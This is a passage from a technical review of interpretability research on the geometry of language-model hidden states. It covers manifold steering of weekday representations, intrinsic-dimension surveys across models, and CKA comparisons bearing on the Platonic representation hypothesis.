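A direct test of shape is to move a hidden state along a fitted curve and compare the results with those of a straight-line move between the same two points. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks involved weekdays, months, letters and ages. For weekdays, the procedure was as follows:

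1. Ask the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and record the hidden states at layer 28 of 32.
2. Reduce the hidden states to the 64 directions with the most variance and average all those with the same correct answer. This gives seven centroids, one for each day.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the centroids in the order of the week.
4. Choose a start and an end, such as Tuesday and Friday, and mark 50 points between them along the curve and another 50 along the straight line.
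5. For each point, put it in place of the hidden state for 16 random prompts, let the remaining layers run and average the resulting probabilities.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's normal outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for everything else. When the model answers "Friday", it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs also form a ring.

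The straight line between two days on opposite sides of a ring passes close to the centre, where no day stands out. On a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 radii from the centre. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly through the days in between. Moving along the straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

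To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far each one lay from the nearest point $q$ on the curve of normal outputs:

$$E=\int_0^1 \min_q\left[-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right]dt.$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability of answer $i$ at point $t$ of the path. The sum is 1 if the two lists of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common, so natural outputs give an energy $E$ close to zero.

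They ran the test in reverse too. Starting from a path along the curve of normal outputs, an optimiser searched for hidden states that would produce it. An $R^2$ score then measured how closely these hidden states followed the original curve, with 1 as a perfect match. The results of both tests, together with the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances along the output curve, were:

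| Task | Distance correlation: curve / straight | Energy: curve / straight | $R^2$: optimised / straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The curve had lower energy in every task, by an average factor of 2.8. The energies are most reliable for comparing the two paths within one task. Taken literally, the formula would mean the outputs for ages barely overlap with normal outputs even along the curve, which is hard to reconcile with the smooth transitions the paper reports.

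Part of the curve's advantage comes from the fact that, between Tuesday and Friday, it passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, which are averages of hidden states from prompts with those answers. Putting these centroids into the model should produce Wednesday and Thursday whatever the shape of the path between them. Comparing the curve with a path of straight segments from each day's centroid to the next would show how much the curvature itself contributes. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so a match between the two geometries is less surprising there than in the middle of the network.

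The reverse test avoids the first problem because the optimiser starts from the outputs, but many hidden states can produce the same output. The search covered 32 dimensions, while eight probabilities that add up to 1 have only seven degrees of freedom. The solution the optimiser finds may therefore depend on how it searches. The match with the curve was also only moderate in the test on ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to a surface. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. From the prompt alone, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its hidden states formed a curved sheet. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid but not up or down. This result is harder to attribute to associations from training, since the words had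 no such arrangement before the prompt.

The experiments show that later layers respond in an orderly way to hidden states along the curve, but not that the model itself moves along the curve when it adds four days to Monday. It could reach the right centroid in another way, such as by retrieving a stored answer for each combination of day and number. Studying this would require changing the intermediate results of the calculation, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as future work.

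### Emotions in stories

*Meandering on Manifolds*, a post from Goodfire, the AI interpretability company where much of the work on manifold steering took place, looks for a similar geometry in emotions. Emotions are harder to study than weekdays, which have a known order and are single words that the model can give as answers. A passage can be sad and angry at once, and its emotion affects many later words without any of them having to name it.

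The researchers again used Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence of a short story, they asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for each of surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. In separate runs without any questions, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence and fitted a manifold to these states. As a story's mood changed, its hidden states traced a path along this manifold.

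The centroids of the six emotions had a layout similar to one that psychologists use for human judgements, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. Goodfire plotted the model's layout with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. With only six centroids, a resemblance between two-dimensional plots is weak evidence, and it should be compared with the resemblance found when the emotion labels are shuffled.

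The paths also reveal little on their own, because each story will trace some path along a surface fitted to the hidden states of many stories, whether or not the surface has anything to do with emotion. Goodfire mentions that probes could read the emotions from the hidden states very accurately, which shows that the information is present, but the post reports no steering. A test like the one for weekdays would move a hidden state from sadness to joy along the fitted surface and along a straight line, then compare how the model continues the story. Researchers would have to judge whole passages instead of eight probabilities and decide what a natural halfway point between sadness and joy looks like.

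## How manifolds compare between models

Researchers found the ring of weekdays and the category vectors for animals in a handful of models, and another model could arrange the same concepts differently. Two models usually differ in width and tokeniser, and their coordinates are unrelated. Researchers can still compare the dimension of their manifolds because it is a single number, but it doesn't show which concepts are close together. To compare arrangements, they need a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

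### The profile in 28 models

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) surveyed 28 open-weight models. Most answered multiple-choice questions from ten datasets covering news topics, film reviews, grammar, causal reasoning and school subjects. The Pythia models did arithmetic and compared years instead. The researchers recorded vectors at the last token of each prompt and estimated their dimension with TwoNN, GRIDE on the 20th and 40th neighbours, and the maximum-likelihood estimator on 12 to 24 neighbours. All three gave similar trends.

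The estimates rose from low values in the early layers to a peak in the middle and then fell. This profile was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, before the model adds them to the hidden state. The changes in the hidden states were more gradual. Cheng and colleagues found a rise and fall in the hidden states of five models, so the survey supports their finding less directly than its size suggests. The estimates also start low partly because every prompt ends in "Answer:", which gives every last token the same initial embedding.

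Larger models tended to reach the peak earlier in the stack of layers, and the Llama and Pythia families had distinct profiles. But the peak appeared only where a model did clearly better than guessing. On the four-option exam questions, for example, the GPT-2 models were right only 21–25% of the time, about what guessing would give. Part of the effect of size may therefore come from whether a model can do the task.

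Size had no clear effect on height. Almost all estimates lay between 5 and 37, whatever the model's width or number of layers. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that larger models end with a lower dimension, but their own last-layer values don't support this:

| Model | Science exam questions | Causal reasoning | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
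| GPT-2 XL | 18.5 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.7 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.9 | 26.3 | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 22.5 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

GPT-2 XL ends higher than GPT-2 Small on all nine datasets for which the paper lists values, and Llama 2 13B ends higher than Llama 2 7B on six of them. Further training can matter more than size, but the direction of its effect varies. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, ends lower than its base model on all nine datasets, while the chat version of Llama 2 7B ends higher than its base model on all nine.

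The link between low last-layer dimension and high accuracy, which Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers, was weak in the survey. Among the six Llama models, the correlation between dimension and accuracy ranged from −0.02 to −0.72, depending on the dataset. Among all models that did better than guessing, it ranged from −0.81 to 0.25.

### Peaks that hardly depend on width

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* gives the peak dimension of hidden states in a smaller and a larger model from each of three families:

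| Model | Width | Layers | TwoNN peak | Maximum-likelihood peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The peak TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension stays between 19 and 22 while the model width grows from 768 to 2,048, so the peak falls from almost 3% of the width to about 1%.

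In all three families, the larger model has a slightly higher peak dimension with both estimators. Each estimate uses only about 1,800 hidden states, so TwoNN has a random error of about 0.5 at a dimension of 20, and the gap of 0.4 between the two Pythia models could easily be due to chance. The larger models also have more layers, and the maximum of 48 noisy estimates tends to be higher than the maximum of 12. But nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension more as the true dimension rises, which could hide a real difference. Cheng and colleagues used far more points and found higher peaks in the larger Pythia models. It is still unclear whether the peak grows slowly with model size.

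### Why numbers from different studies don't match

Comparing the survey's range of 5 to 37 with the six peaks of 19 to 22 doesn't support conclusions about the models, because the two studies collected and measured their data differently. The survey recorded the same single token for every prompt, so by Osman and colleagues' reasoning, its estimates describe how one token varies with context. The six-model study recorded every token in passages from Wikipedia, so its clouds mix many words, and tokens from the same passage also share much of their context. The two studies also used different numbers of points. The survey's datasets have between 872 and 7,600 prompts, and its GRIDE estimates use neighbours up to the 40th, while TwoNN uses only the first two.

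The choice of text alone can change the estimated dimension by a factor of two. In Llama 2 13B, the survey's last-layer estimate is 12.6 for film reviews and 26.3 for causal reasoning, with about 1,000 prompts for each. The choice of text can also change which model has the higher estimate. Llama 2 13B is above Llama 2 7B on causal reasoning but below it on news topics. The estimator also affects the result. In the six-model study, the maximum-likelihood peaks are 4 to 8 higher than the TwoNN peaks for the same hidden states.

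A comparison between models therefore needs to use the same texts, token position, and numbers of points and neighbours for every model. It also needs to record activations at the same point within the layer, because feed-forward outputs and hidden states have different profiles. Different tokenisers still make comparison difficult, because a word that is one token in one model may be three in another.

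### Centred kernel alignment

The usual way to compare arrangements is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from the same $n$ inputs in both models. In each model, we subtract the average and calculate the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table of $n \times n$ numbers. The tables have the same size even if the models have different widths. If $K$ is the first model's table and $L$ the second's, then

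$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables of dot products. Rotating a model's hidden states doesn't change the dot products, and rescaling the states multiplies every dot product by the same factor, so neither affects the score.

Suppose one model places "cold", "warm" and "hot" on a line at −1, 0 and 1. A second model places them in the same order, also evenly spaced, but on a longer line pointing in another direction. Its score with the first model is exactly 1. A third model places "cold" at −1, "hot" at 0 and "warm" at 1, and its score with the first model is 0.25.

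That score of 0.25 is below the average of 0.5 for random assignments. Of the six ways to assign the three words to the three positions, two (the correct order and its mirror image) score 1 and the other four score 0.25.

### The permutation control

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how the baseline similarity between unrelated models distorts comparisons. If two unrelated models each spread their variance evenly over $D$ directions, their raw CKA for $n$ inputs is on average about $D/(D+n)$. With 100 inputs, it is about 0.33 for 50 directions and 0.5 for 100. Wider models can therefore look more alike even when they are unrelated. The cause is the same self-pairs that bias the participation ratio.

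Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 64-layer models have 4,096, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

The remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its hidden state for "dog" is paired with the other model's state for "justice". Shuffling leaves the shape of each cloud unchanged but destroys any correspondence between them. After a few hundred shuffles, the researcher takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold $\gamma$ and rescales the real score:

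$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{calibrated}} = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathrm{CKA}-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the raw score is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.5. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest over all pairs for that shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues used this control to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some are trained on images and others on text. After calibration, the trend towards higher CKA in larger models largely disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Measures based on neighbours have a much lower baseline, because two unrelated models share only about 1% of their 10 nearest neighbours among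 1,000 inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, not only in whether they use near or distant points.

### How context moves a concept

Hu and colleagues applied CKA to 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They used 200 shuffles and a version of the formula that leaves out self-pairs. In one comparison, they recorded 40 words, from "belief" to "carpet", in 100 Wikipedia extracts each, giving a cloud of 100 points per word. CKA then measures whether contexts that affect a word similarly in one model also do so in another. In a second comparison, they put 300 words into the same prompts and compared how the words lie relative to one another. At the same relative depth, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 in both comparisons, with a modest drop near the output.

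The study focused on how context changes a word's hidden state. It recorded the hidden states of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, which asked the model to think of, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of these five prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral one. In the four models reported, the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in the displacements. It would account for almost all of the variance if context added the same vector to every word, so the displacement depends on the word.

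Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Abstract words scattered more, but the measure compares each word's direction with the average direction of all words in the same prompt. It shows that abstract words stray further from this average, but does not show that a single abstract word moves in very different directions from prompt to prompt.

The displacements also carry over from one model to another. The researchers predicted how held-out words move in three target models by averaging the movements of all the remaining words there, weighted by how similarly the words move in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, if "justice" moves much like "mercy" and "freedom" in Qwen, those two words count heavily in predicting how "justice" moves in Llama-3.1-8B. These predictions matched the real movements better than predictions with shuffled weights, which were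 close to useless.

### Benchmark score and size

Hu and colleagues then asked which models' displacements most resemble those of Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest score in their set on the MMLU benchmark. Among the other models with a known score, similarity to Qwen2.5-32B, measured by CKA, had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and 0.31 with model size. The correlation with size was not statistically significant. A measure that compares the main directions the displacements span gave a smaller gap, with correlations of 0.81 for MMLU score and 0.67 for size.

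The benchmark score may be a proxy for something else, such as how recently a model was trained and on what data. Meta's Llama 2 7B from 2023 scores 45, while Qwen2.5-7B from 2024 scores 74 with the same number of weights. Newer models' training data is probably also more like the reference model's. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate capability from data quality.

The models are not independent either. The p-values imply a sample of 16 models, and five of those are smaller versions of the reference model. Three others, the Ministral models, are compressed from another model in the set. A stronger test would repeat the analysis with a reference model from another family and count each family once.

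### Differences between concepts

A different approach is to rotate one model's cloud to fit the other's, then compare vectors directly. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 language models and 25 vision models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They reduced each model to its 500 directions of highest variance and whitened them, then fitted a rotation (or reflection) on 10,000 matched items and tested it on other items. In the concept-level comparison, each item was a concept's centroid.

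After the rotation, two language models agreed more closely on the direction from one concept to another than on the positions of single concepts. The step between two concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 between the models, compared with 0.36 for the positions.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.36 comes mainly from how the method handles each model's average. The researchers subtracted the average before fitting the rotation, then added it back without rotating it to match the other model. The average cancels when one concept's position is subtracted from another's, but it remains in each individual position. If the centred positions had a cosine of 0.91 and each model then added an unrelated vector 1.24 times as long as a typical centred position, the cosine would fall to $0.91/(1+1.24^2)$, or 0.36.

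For randomly chosen pairs, differences between concepts should agree about as well as centred positions do. Subtracting an unrelated concept doubles both the expected dot product and the expected squared lengths, so the ratio stays the same. A control in the paper supports this, since the offset between two models has nearly the same direction for every input, even in untrained models. The 0.91 score is therefore good evidence that language models arrange concepts similarly around their averages. The 0.36 score mostly reflects where those averages lie, so it doesn't show that models share directions but not positions.

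The agreement was weaker for whole texts. On image captions, the average cosine for differences between language models was 0.73. Keeping only the 20 directions with the most variance raised it to 0.84, so agreement is strongest in those directions.

### Shared architecture

Because all these language models are transformers, they might produce similar arrangements even before they learn anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. The untrained versions had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less alike. But Shang and colleagues found almost no agreement between untrained models.

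The two results probably differ because the measures pick up different things. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so prompts with similar wording produce similar hidden states. The 800 problems come from four benchmarks with different formats and lengths, and almost any network would preserve those differences. A permutation control would not remove the resulting similarity between models, because it isn't due to chance. Untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, whereas chance would give less than 1%. Whitening reduces the effect of this similarity by giving the few directions that carry these differences the same weight as each of the hundreds of others.

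A high CKA alone is therefore not evidence that two models have learned the same thing. The similarity between trained models may be left over from their untrained state, or training may have replaced one shared arrangement with another. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version would help distinguish these possibilities.

Similarity changes a lot with depth, and architecture doesn't explain this either. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process the question in similar ways and then diverge as they prepare an answer.

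### Shared text and a shared world

Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in data and tasks makes models more similar.

Simple statistics about which words occur together explain only part of the agreement. In Hu and colleagues' study, language models resembled one another much more than they resembled Word2Vec and GloVe. Scrambling the words across prompts also made the language models less similar to one another, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. But these controls don't rule out shared training text as the cause, because two large models can learn the same subtle patterns from the same web pages.

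Vision models provide better evidence that overlapping text doesn't fully explain the agreement between models. Differences between concepts had an average cosine of 0.49 between vision and language models, well below the 0.91 between language models but far above the level for untrained models. Some of the vision models, such as CLIP, learned from images with captions, but DINO learned from images alone. On matched images and captions, DINO agreed with Llama 3 8B about as well as CLIP did (0.306 and 0.311). This suggests that some of the agreement comes from the objects that photographs and sentences both describe. But people chose what to photograph and write about, so both kinds of data also reflect human interests.

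Usama and Chang found that, overall, models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed (CKA of 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). The difference was clear for science questions and common misconceptions, negligible for everyday situations and reversed for mathematics. The overall result is the opposite of what we would expect if models converged by representing the world correctly, and it shows that similar representations don't guarantee correct answers.

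*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses artificial languages whose grammars share their upper rules, which govern overall sentence structure, but differ in their lower rules, which produce the words. The similarities between small transformers trained on these languages roughly matched those between pretrained language models. They also roughly matched a calculation based on the best possible way of predicting the next token. Since that calculation involves no transformer, shared structure in the data could produce such similarities without a shared architecture.

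This fits a more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations, not necessarily on a single reality. For language models, that structure includes both the world and people's habits of writing about it. Separating the two would require training the same architecture on texts that describe the same things but have no common source, such as collections in different languages that aren't translations of each other. The resulting models would then be compared with a pair trained on the same text.
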